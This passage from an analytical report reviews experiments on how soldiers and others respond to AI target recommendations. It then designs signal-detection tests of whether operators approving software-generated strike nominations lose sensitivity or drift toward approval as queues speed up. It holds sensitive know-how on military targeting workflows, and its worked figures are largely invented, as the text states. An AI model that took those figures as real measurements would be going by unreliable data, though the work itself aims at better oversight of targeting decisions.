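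The shift might also be larger in a targeting unit, where operators see only the cases that the machine has flagged. The AI in this experiment could recommend either answer, and the reported c covers both kinds of recommendation, so opposite shifts could offset each other. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, the shifts after yes and no recommendations nearly cancelled out.

Benk and Miller also compared c between two phases, in which participants solved ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. In the second phase, c fell further in the groups that received a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, but not in the unaided group or the group without recommendations. This resembles a drift towards approval, but the feedback stopped at the same time, so participants may have relied on the AI because they could no longer check their own answers. Ten puzzles is also a small sample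 for estimating one person's criterion. If five of them contained the theme, changing the answer to one of those five would move that person's H by 0.2.

Recommendations saved time even though nobody was hurrying the participants. Those who received only a recommendation were the fastest, averaging 28.9 seconds per puzzle (about 125 puzzles an hour). Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation were the slowest, averaging 48.5 seconds (about 74 an hour). A machine's recommendation might therefore lead an operator to shorten reviews before a rising request rate makes it necessary.

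Participants who knew the task better had higher sensitivity but did not differ in criterion, and Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift. The result does not establish this, because the participants were lay people and the lack of a link between knowledge and criterion does not show that recommendations shift the criterion equally for experts and novices.

In 2007 Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman used a task closer to targeting, in which 18 people made engagement decisions in a "sensor to shooter" simulation with imperfect automation. With the more reliable automation, its mistakes harmed accuracy more when it recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. Benk and Miller's comparison of groups with and without recommendations is consistent with this result. The 2007 study measured accuracy and response time, so it cannot show whether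 people's criterion shifted.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) measured response bias in a simulation of an aid for telling friendly soldiers from others. Such an aid can confirm a friend whose transponder answers, but a reading of "unknown" may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. The 24 participants adjusted their bias more appropriately to the aid's reliability when the researchers told them how reliable it was. A shift in bias after a machine's advice can therefore be a correct response to good information, as in the contingent criterion model.

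### Strikes proposed by software and by people

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky found the opposite of automation bias in the largest of the military studies, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026). They built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they claim "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

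Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal and ethical scholars for often assuming that this bias turns human judgement into a rubber stamp.

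The result is good evidence against the worry that soldiers defer to software because a machine seems more objective than a colleague. It is weaker evidence on whether they approve machine recommendations by default. If, hypothetically, personnel approved 95% of the strikes proposed by human analysts and 85% of those proposed by software, they would show a clear aversion to the software while still approving most of its proposals. And unless researchers know which proposals were valid, they cannot tell whether fewer approvals of machine proposals mean fewer wrongful approvals, more wrongful rejections or both.

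The effect of explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But in Benk and Miller's experiment, the recommendation with an explanation lowered c the most and did not significantly raise d′ over working alone. Explanations can make people more willing to accept a machine's advice without making them better at spotting its mistakes. If approvals rose after a unit added explanations, it would need known errors in the queue to tell whether people were evaluating recommendations better or just accepting more of them.

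The setting also differed from a busy targeting cell. The University of Haifa's page on the project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. People who know that researchers are studying their judgement may take more care than they would ten hours into a shift, and survey respondents have no queue of nominations waiting.

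Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. He considers the pace and scale of target production a more serious risk than automation bias, though he says this argument rests on theory, not data. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. Software that produces 50 targets a day, where a human process might find 100 in a year, weakens that restraint. It does so even if every approval is correct, so an analysis of H and F would not measure this harm.

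### West Point cadets and the choice of denominator

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by giving people advice that was right or wrong at random. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tail. They then learned what an AI or a human analyst had concluded and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Each person saw ten aircraft, five easy to identify and five hard.

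The headline result is how often people switched to a wrong answer from the AI on the easy aircraft. Cadets did so in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include trials in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. For trials with wrong advice only, a statistical model that adjusted for differences between the groups predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). Cadets switched about half as often as the public by either measure, but the 3.9% figure is only about half the predicted rate at which cadets follow wrong advice when they receive it.

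Even the second pair includes some people who could not have switched to the AI's wrong answer, because they had already given it. The paper does not report first answers separately, but it does report that in five practice rounds cadets were 77% accurate and the public 52%, which is close to guessing. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates that assume people's first answers on the easy aircraft were as accurate as their practice answers. The final row also assumes that nobody whose first answer matched the wrong advice then changed it.

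| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easy AI trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice and a correct first answer | 11% | 35% |
| Final answer matched the AI's wrong answer, as a share of trials with wrong advice | 31% | 66% |

The third row best shows how the AI influenced people who had first answered correctly. The fourth is closest to F, which counts every wrongful approval, whether the operator deferred to the machine or made the same mistake independently. If an auditor found an F of 0.31 in a targeting unit, comparing it with the 3.9% from West Point would not show that the unit's operators were eight times as biased.

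A more serious problem is that Kahn and colleagues counted every failure to switch to correct advice as algorithm aversion, which they reported at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, should have carried correct advice, and the paper counts 229 cases of aversion, which is 89% of them. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in almost nine out of ten trials with correct advice. In most of the 229 cases, the cadet had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to switch. The paper therefore provides little support for its finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

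Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI help explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause. Their own model gives this explanation limited support. Being a cadet predicted fewer errors, but knowledge and experience of AI did not, and neither did accuracy in practice. The groups also differed in nationality, survey year and incentives, since the cadets earned a small amount of course credit.

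The cadets switched answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had randomised the advice, so the "extensively tested" source was no more accurate, and sensitivity to claims about testing protects an operator only when the claims are true.

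Unlike targeting operators, the cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably kept all these rates down. Answering first also limited overreliance in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments.

### Labels on a weapon sight

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment on a more modest kind of machine assistance, labels like those that image-recognition software produces. Officer cadets watched video clips of about 20 seconds in which a person approached friendly troops and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The cadets aimed with a mouse and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct label, some an incorrect one and some none. In August 2024, 54 cadets watched 12 clear clips each. After finding no effect of the labels, the researchers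 darkened and blurred the footage and tested another 27 cadets in September.

Labels had no significant effect in either round. With clear footage, 79% of decisions were correct when the label was correct, 78% when there was no label and 76% when the label was wrong. With blurred footage, the figures were 69%, 67% and 72%. The samples were too small to rule out a sizeable effect. If each decision is treated as independent, the results are compatible with correct labels changing accuracy, relative to wrong labels, by −5 to +11 percentage points with clear footage and −15 to +9 points with blurred footage.

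A change in criterion could also leave the number of correct decisions about the same, because about half the clips showed a weapon and extra correct shots could offset extra wrongful ones. The published results do not give H and F for each type of label, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

They do allow an estimate of d′ and c for all the clips together. With clear footage, 77.6% of decisions were correct. The paper also gives correct rates of 68.9% for shooting and 96.1% for withholding fire, and infers that cadets hesitated to shoot. This seems to be a misreading, because the paper's own model estimates that, under one set of conditions, cadets shot 68% of people holding a camera in the clear footage and 80% in the blurred footage. Those estimates make sense only if 68.9% is the share of decisions to shoot that were correct and 96.1% is the share of decisions not to shoot that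 were correct. On that reading, and with a weapon in half the clips, the results are as follows.

| Footage | Armed people shot (H) | Unarmed people shot (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.94 | 0.42 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Blurred | 0.90 | 0.53 | 1.2 | −0.7 |

Blurring the footage reduced sensitivity but did not change the criterion. The cadets' responses leaned towards shooting in both rounds (negative c). Much of that lean came from one object, an unusually shaped camera that many cadets mistook for a weapon. They made few mistakes with the phones in the other clips. A close lookalike lowers measured c as well as d′, as it does when software has already selected the nominations, so the negative c need not mean that the cadets were too willing to shoot.

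The labels named what was on the screen without recommending an attack, and cadets could judge the scene for themselves. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge that the clips lacked urgency and were too short to cause fatigue, and they recommend longer sessions with time pressure and poorer visibility.

### Conditions that the experiments left out

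To test whether operators drift towards approval as requests come faster, an experiment would need to vary the request rate and run long enough to reveal a drift. It would also need advice about as reliable as the software in use, and enough known errors to calculate d′ and c. The table compares three of the experiments with these requirements.

| | Request rate varied | Decisions per person | Advice that was correct | d′ and c |
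|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benk and Miller | No | 20 | 70% | Reported |
| Kahn and colleagues | No | 10 | About 50% | Not reported |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | No | 12 | About 50% of labels | Can be estimated overall, but not by label |

Neither the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions any change in the number of requests. The evidence from soldiers and cadets therefore shows how people treat a machine's advice at one pace, but not how the same people would treat it if the pace tripled. Kahn and colleagues set time limits of seven or ten seconds, but they combined these with changes in how much of the aircraft was visible and did not report automation bias for each limit.

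Participants in all three experiments in the table made few decisions. At 60 requests an hour, 20 decisions would take 20 minutes, and Mackworth's watchers showed a clear decline only after the first half hour. Habits that form over weeks, such as no longer opening the supporting imagery, would be even less likely to appear.

The reliability of the advice may matter most. When half of it is wrong, people find out quickly. If each of an operator's first ten nominations had a 0.5 probability of being valid, the chance that all ten would be valid is about one in 1,000. At a probability of 0.9, it is 35%. The Australian cadets who lost faith in the labels after one mistake might have trusted them for much longer if mistakes had been rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate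 than when its accuracy varied. The military experiments that used unreliable advice may therefore understate how readily operators would approve nominations from good software.

Benk and Miller's participants, however, had little at stake in a word puzzle. Soldiers who believe an error could kill someone may keep a stricter criterion, as the stronger aversion in high-damage scenarios suggests. The experiments' results may therefore differ because military personnel are more resistant to machine advice than the public, or because the advice and decisions they faced gave them more reason to resist.

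### Repeated alerts and the cheapest response

Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied alert volume in real clinical work, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians whose software issued drug alerts and reminders about recommended care. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and by a further 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient.

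Clinicians' total workload, measured by visits and patients, was not associated with their acceptance of reminders. Acceptance of new reminders also did not decline steadily over time, which would have suggested that clinicians were becoming numb to them. If targeting operators behaved the same way, a burst of nominations would affect their decisions more than the same number spread evenly over a long shift. This is only an analogy, because the study was observational and no one had established which reminders deserved acceptance. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder they had already considered may have been acting sensibly.

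The more important finding for target approval is that frequent recommendations made clinicians less likely to do what the machine advised. An operator who reacted the same way would reject more nominations as they came faster, and the criterion c would rise.

People who supervise AI agents, software that carries out tasks in many steps, seem to react the opposite way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when users get repeated permission requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Agents produce plans, actions and results faster than users can review them, and users have to judge each request while also trying to get their work done. The paper argues for a position and draws on other research, so it is weaker evidence than a count of approvals at different request rates would be.

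Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train systems on the results of poor oversight. If a developer treated operators' approvals as proof that nominations were valid, each wrong nomination approved without being read would train the software to repeat the mistake. Later measurements of accuracy based on the same approvals would also be too high.

Although their reactions are opposite, clinicians and agent users under pressure both seem to choose the response that takes the least effort at that moment. Dismissing a clinical reminder usually takes a click, while accepting it can mean ordering a test or changing a prescription. Approving an agent's request also takes a click and lets the work continue, while refusing it means working out what the agent should do instead. This hypothesis fits both cases, but neither source tested it by changing how much effort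 a response takes.

For targeting, the hypothesis implies that the default depends on the procedure around the decision. If an operator can approve with one click but has to write a justification for each rejection, a faster queue should lower c. If approval starts a damage estimate and a call to a legal adviser, while rejected nominations disappear from the screen, a faster queue should raise c. Two units with the same software and request rate could drift in opposite directions, and averaging their results could show no drift.

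## Designing a test that separates lost sensitivity from a shifted criterion

None of the military experiments reported results for different request rates, so a unit that wants to know how its operators respond to a faster queue will have to test them. The test replays past nominations on the operational display at several request rates and scores each approval against what investigators have since established about the target. Choosing the nominations and analysing the results are difficult because several common shortcuts make a shift in criterion look like a loss of sensitivity.

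### Choosing the nominations

Reviewers first establish whether each nomination was valid, using evidence that the operator being tested will not see, such as later imagery or a ground report. They should apply a written legal standard and should not know what the original operator decided. The display then shows the operator being tested only what was available at the time of the original decision.

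The invalid nominations should be errors the software actually made. Archived errors are a biased sample because someone had to notice them, and the most convincing ones may never have been noticed. A unit can find harder cases by running the software over a training area where every vehicle's identity is known and keeping its wrong nominations.

Each operator should see a nomination only once, at a randomly assigned request rate. Otherwise difficulty may change along with the request rate. Suppose, in an invented example, that operators approve 90% of valid nominations, 10% of easy invalid ones and 40% of hard invalid ones, however busy they are. If a fifth of the invalid nominations are hard in quiet periods and four-fifths are hard in busy ones, the false-alarm rate F rises from 0.16 to 0.34. An analyst would calculate that d′ fell from 2.3 to 1.7 and c from −0.1 to −0.4, although no operator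 had changed. Comparing busy and quiet days in old records risks this error, as does raising the request rate by lowering the software's cut-off, which changes both prior validity and the kind of errors in the queue.

### How many nominations the test needs

The share of valid nominations in the test should be close to the share in operations, because people adjust their criterion to how common invalid cases are. When invalid cases are rare, a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate (F) therefore takes many trials. If 5% of nominations are invalid, 1,000 trials contain 50 invalid cases, and the 95% interval around an F of 0.3 is about ±13 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/50)).

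For d′, with nᵥ valid and nᵢ invalid nominations and φ as the height of the standard normal curve, the standard error is approximately:

SE(d′) = √{H(1 − H) / [nᵥ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [nᵢ φ(z(F))²]}

The standard error of c is half that of d′. If H is 0.93 in the same test, d′ is 2.0 ± 0.4 and c is −0.5 ± 0.2. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 50 invalid nominations. With 1,000 trials at each of two request rates, the interval around the difference in d′ is wider than ±0.5, so the test could easily miss a fall in one operator's d′ from 2.0 to 1.5. At 60 nominations an hour, each set of 1,000 would take almost 17 hours.

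If half the nominations in a test queue were invalid, 100 trials would supply 50 invalid cases. Operators would probably reject more readily than usual, so the measured criterion, c, would not describe their normal work. The measured sensitivity, d′, might still describe it, because Caruso and colleagues found that rarity strongly shifted the criterion but had little effect on sensitivity. A unit could therefore use a short, evenly mixed session to get a rough estimate of each operator's sensitivity, and pool data from many operators to measure the criterion at operational prior validity.

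The rest of this section uses an invented test with 24 operators, a prior validity of 0.9 and request rates of 20, 60 and 180 an hour. Every operator works at all three rates, so differences between people cannot pass for effects of the rate. Each operator completes three six-hour shifts on separate days, and each shift has three two-hour blocks, one at each rate. Half the operators work through the rates in these orders:

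| | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 1 | 20 | 60 | 180 |
| Shift 2 | 60 | 180 | 20 |
| Shift 3 | 180 | 20 | 60 |

The other half follow each row backwards. Each rate then appears equally often early and late in a shift, which separates its effect from that of fatigue. Each rate also follows every other rate equally often, which matters because habits carry over. Swaroop's participants, for example, stayed fast after their timers disappeared.

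Operators spend the same number of hours at each rate, so they make fewer decisions at the slower rates. Each operator judges 12 invalid nominations at the slowest rate, 36 at the middle rate and 108 at the fastest. The estimate is therefore least precise at the slowest rate, which serves as the baseline. If it is too imprecise, the unit should add more blocks at that rate.

### Ratings, response times and unequal variances

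Operators should approve or reject each nomination and then rate their confidence as low, medium or high. The answers form a six-point scale from "reject, high confidence" to "approve, high confidence". Asking for the rating second keeps it from adding to the measured response time for the decision. A rating that takes two seconds uses a tenth of the review time available at 180 requests an hour, so operators should give ratings at every request rate to keep the conditions comparable.

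The analyst builds an ROC curve by moving a cut-off along the scale. Counting only high-confidence approvals as "yes" gives the pair of F and H for the strictest cut-off. Adding medium-confidence approvals gives the next pair, and so on, for five points in total. The analyst then converts both rates to z-scores and plots them against each other. *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis* (Szalma and Hancock, 2013) explains that a straight line is consistent with normal distributions and that a slope of 1 supports the assumption of equal variances.

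The slope, s, estimates the standard deviation of the invalid distribution divided by that of the valid one. If it differs from 1, d′ changes with the criterion, and the analyst should use dₐ, which measures the distance between the means relative to both standard deviations:

dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

The matching criterion, cₐ, is −√2 × s × [z(H) + z(F)] / [(1 + s)√(1 + s²)]. Both reduce to the ordinary d′ and c when s is 1.

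*Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) illustrates the error with a signal distribution 1.5 times as wide as the noise distribution. The table applies this example to an operator who changes only the cut-off.

| Cut-off | H | F | d′ | dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.63 | 0.16 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Middle | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
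| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.18 |

An auditor who relied on d′ would conclude that this operator had lost half their sensitivity, when the operator had only become more willing to approve.

When variances are unequal, collecting more data makes a criterion shift more likely to produce a significant difference in d′. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein (2024), in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, simulated memory experiments in which two conditions had the same sensitivity but different criteria. A sound measure should show a significant difference in about 5% of such experiments. With unequal variances, d′ differed significantly in up to 100% of them when there were 100 participants and 256 trials in each condition. The rate for dₐ stayed near 5%, with a few minor exceptions. Levi and colleagues estimated the slope separately for each simulated participant and excluded anyone with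 fewer than three usable ROC points in either condition.

Nobody seems to have measured the slope for target approval. In visual detection and recognition memory, the signal distribution is usually wider, as in the table. For target approval, invalid nominations could vary more than valid ones, because lorries, decoys and surrendering soldiers are invalid for different reasons. A shift towards approval would then raise d′ and could hide a real loss of sensitivity.

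If confidence ratings take too long, response times can sometimes replace them, because people answer faster when the evidence is clearer. Miyoshi and colleagues compared the two methods in 11 sets of visual detection data from 1,152 people. Average sensitivity (dₐ) was 1.36 from response times and 1.43 from confidence ratings, and within each data set the two estimates correlated at 0.88 on average. Individual estimates of the difference in spread had an average correlation of only 0.45. Response times worked poorly for memory tasks, and they suspect that long time limits and secondary tasks also make response times less useful. An operator who has three minutes for a review, or who is also supervising aircraft, should therefore give confidence ratings.

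### Combining operators without distorting the result

With only 12 invalid nominations at the slow rate, some operators will approve none or all of them, which makes z(F) infinite. In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, Hautus (1995) used simulations to compare two remedies. The 1/(2N) rule replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials used to calculate that rate. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to all four cells of the outcome table, whether or not any rate is extreme. Hautus found that the log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d′, whereas the 1/(2N) rule could underestimate or overestimate it.

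Under either rule, a very lenient operator can still appear less sensitive than they are. In one simulation with a true d′ of 1 and a false alarm rate of 0.95, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d′ of 0.56 from 100 trials.

The log-linear rule causes a different problem when valid nominations greatly outnumber invalid ones. An operator who approved all 108 valid and all 12 invalid nominations would have a corrected H of 108.5/109 and a corrected F of 12.5/13. These rates give a d′ of 0.84, although the operator did not distinguish valid nominations from invalid ones. The analyst can avoid this by adding constants in proportion to the share of each type, here 0.9 to each count for valid nominations and 0.1 to each count for invalid ones. Both rates then become 0.992, and d′ is 0.

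Averaging H and F across operators before calculating d′ can help avoid extreme rates, but it can also make a shift in criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose that, in another invented example, all operators have a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 when the queue is slow. When it speeds up, half become lenient, with a c of −1, and half become strict, with a c of +1. The average H is now 0.74 and the average F is 0.26, which give a d′ of 1.28 and a c of 0, even though every operator still has a d′ of 2 and none still has a c of 0.

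A hierarchical model avoids most of these problems by estimating individuals and the group together. For a single decision, the equal-variance model is:

probability of approval = Φ(−c + d′x)

Here x is ½ for a valid nomination and −½ for an invalid one. Standard statistical software can fit this equation as a probit regression in which each operator has their own c and d′ at each request rate. In the model, these values vary around a group average, and uncertain individual estimates are pulled towards it. If the group's d′ averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, an operator whose few trials give an estimate of 2.6 with a standard error of 0.5 ends up with about 2.1. With more trials, the estimate would move less towards the average. Hit or false-alarm rates of 0 or 1 need no correction.

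The model should also allow some nominations to be harder than others, because all the operators judge the same set and one misleading image could affect every score. A version for ratings can estimate unequal variances. Because the model pulls estimates towards the average, a few operators who approve without reading may look more like their colleagues than they are, so the analyst should look for them separately.

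A program error can distort the results as much as a poor method can. As a basic check, analysts can compare the program's output with MRC CBU's *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*, a table from a Cambridge research unit, which gives a d′ of 2.17 for an H of 0.95 and an F of 0.3. They should not use the table's column for an F of 0.5, because it contains the values for 0.45.

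### Finding approvals that nobody read

Three kinds of evidence help to distinguish unread approvals from poor sensitivity or a lenient criterion.

Catch items are nominations so plainly invalid that anyone who looked would reject them, such as an empty field labelled "missile launcher". If an operator approves a fifth of them, they are probably approving about a fifth of the queue unread. With only 20 catch items, an operator who rejects them all could still be approving up to 14% of nominations unread, at the 95% confidence level. The items should be rare and varied so that operators do not learn to look for them, and the analyst should exclude them when calculating F.

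Response times provide a second check. A unit can measure the shortest time an operator needs to open the imagery and locate the object, then count the responses faster than that. If operators approve valid and invalid nominations at the same rate in those fast responses, they are not using the evidence. A slow response does not prove that the operator read the nomination, because they may have been looking at something else. A log of the images opened helps identify these cases.

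Unread approvals also change the shape of the ROC curve. If an operator reads every nomination, the analyst can bring F close to 0 by counting only high-confidence approvals. If the operator approves 20% unread and marks them as high confidence, F cannot fall below 0.2 however strict the cut-off is. For an operator whose careful decisions have a d′ of 2, a cut-off that would otherwise give an F of 0.01 and an H of 0.37 gives 0.21 and 0.50. In z-scores, the curve's slope falls from about 5 at the strict end to about 1.2 at the lenient end. Unequal variances alone would produce a straight line, so a bend points to a mixture of read and unread approvals. This check fails if operators give their unread approvals random ratings, which is a reason to use it alongside the other two.

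### When reviewers disagree about validity

Reviewers will disagree about some nominations even after seeing all the evidence. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) proposed a method for events that are partly signal and partly not. Its main example is air traffic control, where the rules define a conflict as two aircraft within five nautical miles of each other, but a controller may reasonably treat six miles as a warning. The method gives each event a signal value, s, between 0 and 1 (not the slope s above). In the example, s is 0.90 at five miles and 0.87 at six.

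The response can also have a degree, r, taken from a confidence rating. An event then counts as a hit to the degree min(s, r) and as a false alarm to the degree max(r − s, 0). When the answer is only yes or no, each approval counts as a hit of s and a false alarm of 1 − s. The rates become:

H = (sum of s over approved nominations) / (sum of s over all nominations)

F = (sum of 1 − s over approved nominations) / (sum of 1 − s over all nominations)

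The analyst puts these rates into the usual formulas for d′ and c.

Suppose that five reviewers judge 100 nominations, again with invented results. All five agree that 60 are valid and 20 are invalid. They vote three to two that the other 20 are valid, so each of those has an s of 0.6. An operator approves 54 of the valid nominations, 12 of the disputed ones and 4 of the invalid ones. The table compares the fuzzy method with three simpler treatments.

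| Treatment of the 20 disputed nominations | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy, with s = 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| All counted as valid | 0.83 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| All counted as invalid | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Left out | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.1 | −0.2 |

The same decisions produce a d′ anywhere from 1.5 to 2.1. Leaving out the disputed cases gives the highest value because it removes the hardest decisions.

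Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that choosing signal values can be subjective and that the method can penalise people who may answer only yes or no. An operator who approved exactly the 80 nominations that a majority called valid would still have an F of 0.29. Operators who happened to receive more disputed cases would score worse. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest using ratings as the response, rounding the signal values, or repeating the ordinary analysis with different cut-offs for what counts as a signal.

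The original paper argued that fuzzy rates can be used in the standard formulas because s and r already capture the fuzziness. Szalma and Hancock questioned this because the formulas assume two normal distributions with equal variances, and rates built from partial memberships might not meet that assumption. Their own ROC curves supported the standard formulas, and the fuzzy method gave higher sensitivity than the traditional one when the stimuli were ambiguous. But Hancock helped to develop the method, and their example uses seven grades of response, so these results only weakly support applying it to plain approvals.

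The fuzzy method is also open to a legal objection, because a vote of three to two does not make a person 60% targetable. When civilian status is disputed, counting the nomination as invalid is closer to the rule on doubt in Article 50 of Additional Protocol I than scoring it 0.6. The fuzzy method is better suited to disputes about facts, such as whether a blurred shape is a launcher. A unit should choose its main treatment before the test and report the others beside it, so that nobody can pick the most flattering score afterwards.

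### A specimen result

The next table shows invented results for the 24 operators. The test included three catch items for every 120 ordinary nominations. The unit had found that nobody could locate the object in under five seconds.

| | 20 an hour | 60 an hour | 180 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid nominations judged | 288 | 864 | 2,592 |
| H | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
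| d′ (95% interval) | 2.2 (2.0 to 2.4) | 2.2 (2.0 to 2.4) | 1.6 (1.4 to 1.8) |
| c | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Change in c from first block to third | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| ROC in z-scores | Straight, slope 1 | Straight, slope 1 | Bent |
| Catch items approved | 0 of 72 | 2 of 216 | 130 of 648 |
| Responses under five seconds | 0% | 1% | 20% |
| d′ without those responses | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| c without those responses | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
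| Implied R without those responses | 4.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

The evidence is thinnest at 20 an hour, where there are the fewest invalid nominations. The hit rate (H) hardly changes while the false-alarm rate (F) more than doubles, so a commander who checked only whether operators were approving valid targets would not notice the change.

The d′ and c lines show that F rises for different reasons at different request rates. Between 20 and 60 requests an hour, d′ stays at 2.2 and c falls by 0.3, so operators discriminate as well as before but approve on weaker evidence. Between 60 and 180, d′ falls by 0.6 and c by another 0.2, which on its own would suggest that operators became both less perceptive and more lenient.

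The criterion falls by 0.1 over a shift at every rate. At 20 requests an hour, each block position has only 96 invalid nominations, so the interval around that change is at least ±0.2, and the data cannot show whether fatigue has a larger effect at one rate than another.

The straight ROC with a slope of 1 supports the use of d′ at the two slower rates. The bend at 180 an hour casts doubt on d′ at that rate, and the next two lines explain it. Operators approved a fifth of the catch items and answered a fifth of all nominations in less time than it takes to find the object. Without the fast responses, d′ is 1.8 and c is −0.6, the same criterion as at 60 an hour. The faster queue therefore reduced sensitivity in the decisions that operators made with care, but it did not shift their criterion. That loss of sensitivity would have raised F from 0.31 to 0.38, and unread approvals account for the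 rest of the increase to 0.51. The figures without fast responses could still be misleading if operators skipped the nominations that looked easy, so the analyst should compare the difficulty of the skipped nominations with that of the rest.

The implied payoff ratio shows how operators' cut-offs relate to the standard of proof. It halves between 20 and 60 requests an hour, then rises slightly at 180, because a less sensitive operator would need a c of about −0.7 to keep the same standard as at 60. If commanders had set R at 20, operators would be too lenient at all three rates.

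Bustamante (2007), in *The A-B Signal Detection Theory Model*, questions whether signal detection theory separates detection from the decision to respond. In his experiment, participants' criteria depended jointly on how common the target stimulus was and how much it differed from the baseline. He proposes measures a and b in place of d′ and c. His result does not by itself rule out the standard model, since the formula c* = ln β*/d′ predicts that the best criterion depends on both.

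### What a simulation cannot reproduce

Operators in a simulation know that an approval will not kill anyone, which may make them more willing to approve, or less careful about either kind of error. They also don't face the command pressure of real service, where a superior on the line may want a launcher destroyed before it fires, or may have just dealt with an inquiry into a wrongful strike. The test could include a scripted call from a commander in half the blocks and measure how far the criterion c moves, though operators would know that the call could not affect their careers.

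Operators who know they are being scored will probably read more carefully than usual, so a test with no unread approvals is weak evidence that they read everything in service. Any unread approvals that do occur are strong evidence of a problem. Running the test during ordinary training shifts over several weeks might reduce the effect of being scored.

These differences probably affect c more than d′, because sensitivity depends heavily on the display, the evidence and the time available, which the test can copy. The change in c between request rates may also be more reliable than its level at any one rate, if stakes and pressure have similar effects at every rate. They may not, since a commander's impatience could grow with the queue. To check how closely the test matches normal work, a unit would have to place some known invalid nominations in the live queue and block their execution.

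## Estimating operators' errors from combat records without ground truth

Combat records, unlike simulated tests, do not show which nominated targets were valid, and what anyone later learns about a target depends on the operator's decision. Forces strike approved targets, and someone may examine the site afterward, but usually nobody looks again at rejected ones. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and medical researchers call it verification bias. In medicine, it arises because doctors usually perform a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only on patients whose first test was positive.

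Operator B, from the first worked example, approves 840 valid and 69 invalid nominations out of a hypothetical 1,000 and rejects the other 91. Investigators who checked every approval but no rejections would find the 69 wrongful approvals, but they could not calculate the wrongful approval rate, F, without knowing how many of the 91 rejected nominations were also invalid. The true value of F is 0.69, but they could only place it between 0.43 (69/160), if all 91 were invalid, and 1, if none were.

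Checking a random sample of the rejections would solve this. If a unit checked one approval in ten and one rejection in two, the analyst would count each checked approval as ten cases and each checked rejection as two. The correction fails if investigators don't select cases at random, for example if the selection depends on whether a journalist could reach the village.

Investigators' mistakes also matter, especially when most targets are valid. Suppose they wrongly label 2% of valid targets as invalid. Operator A approves 757 valid and 16 invalid nominations, so these mistakes would raise the apparent number of wrongful approvals from 16 to about 31.

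### A bound from the approval rate

The least demanding method needs only prior validity, p, and the approval rate, A, which is the share of all nominations that the operator approves. The two are related by:
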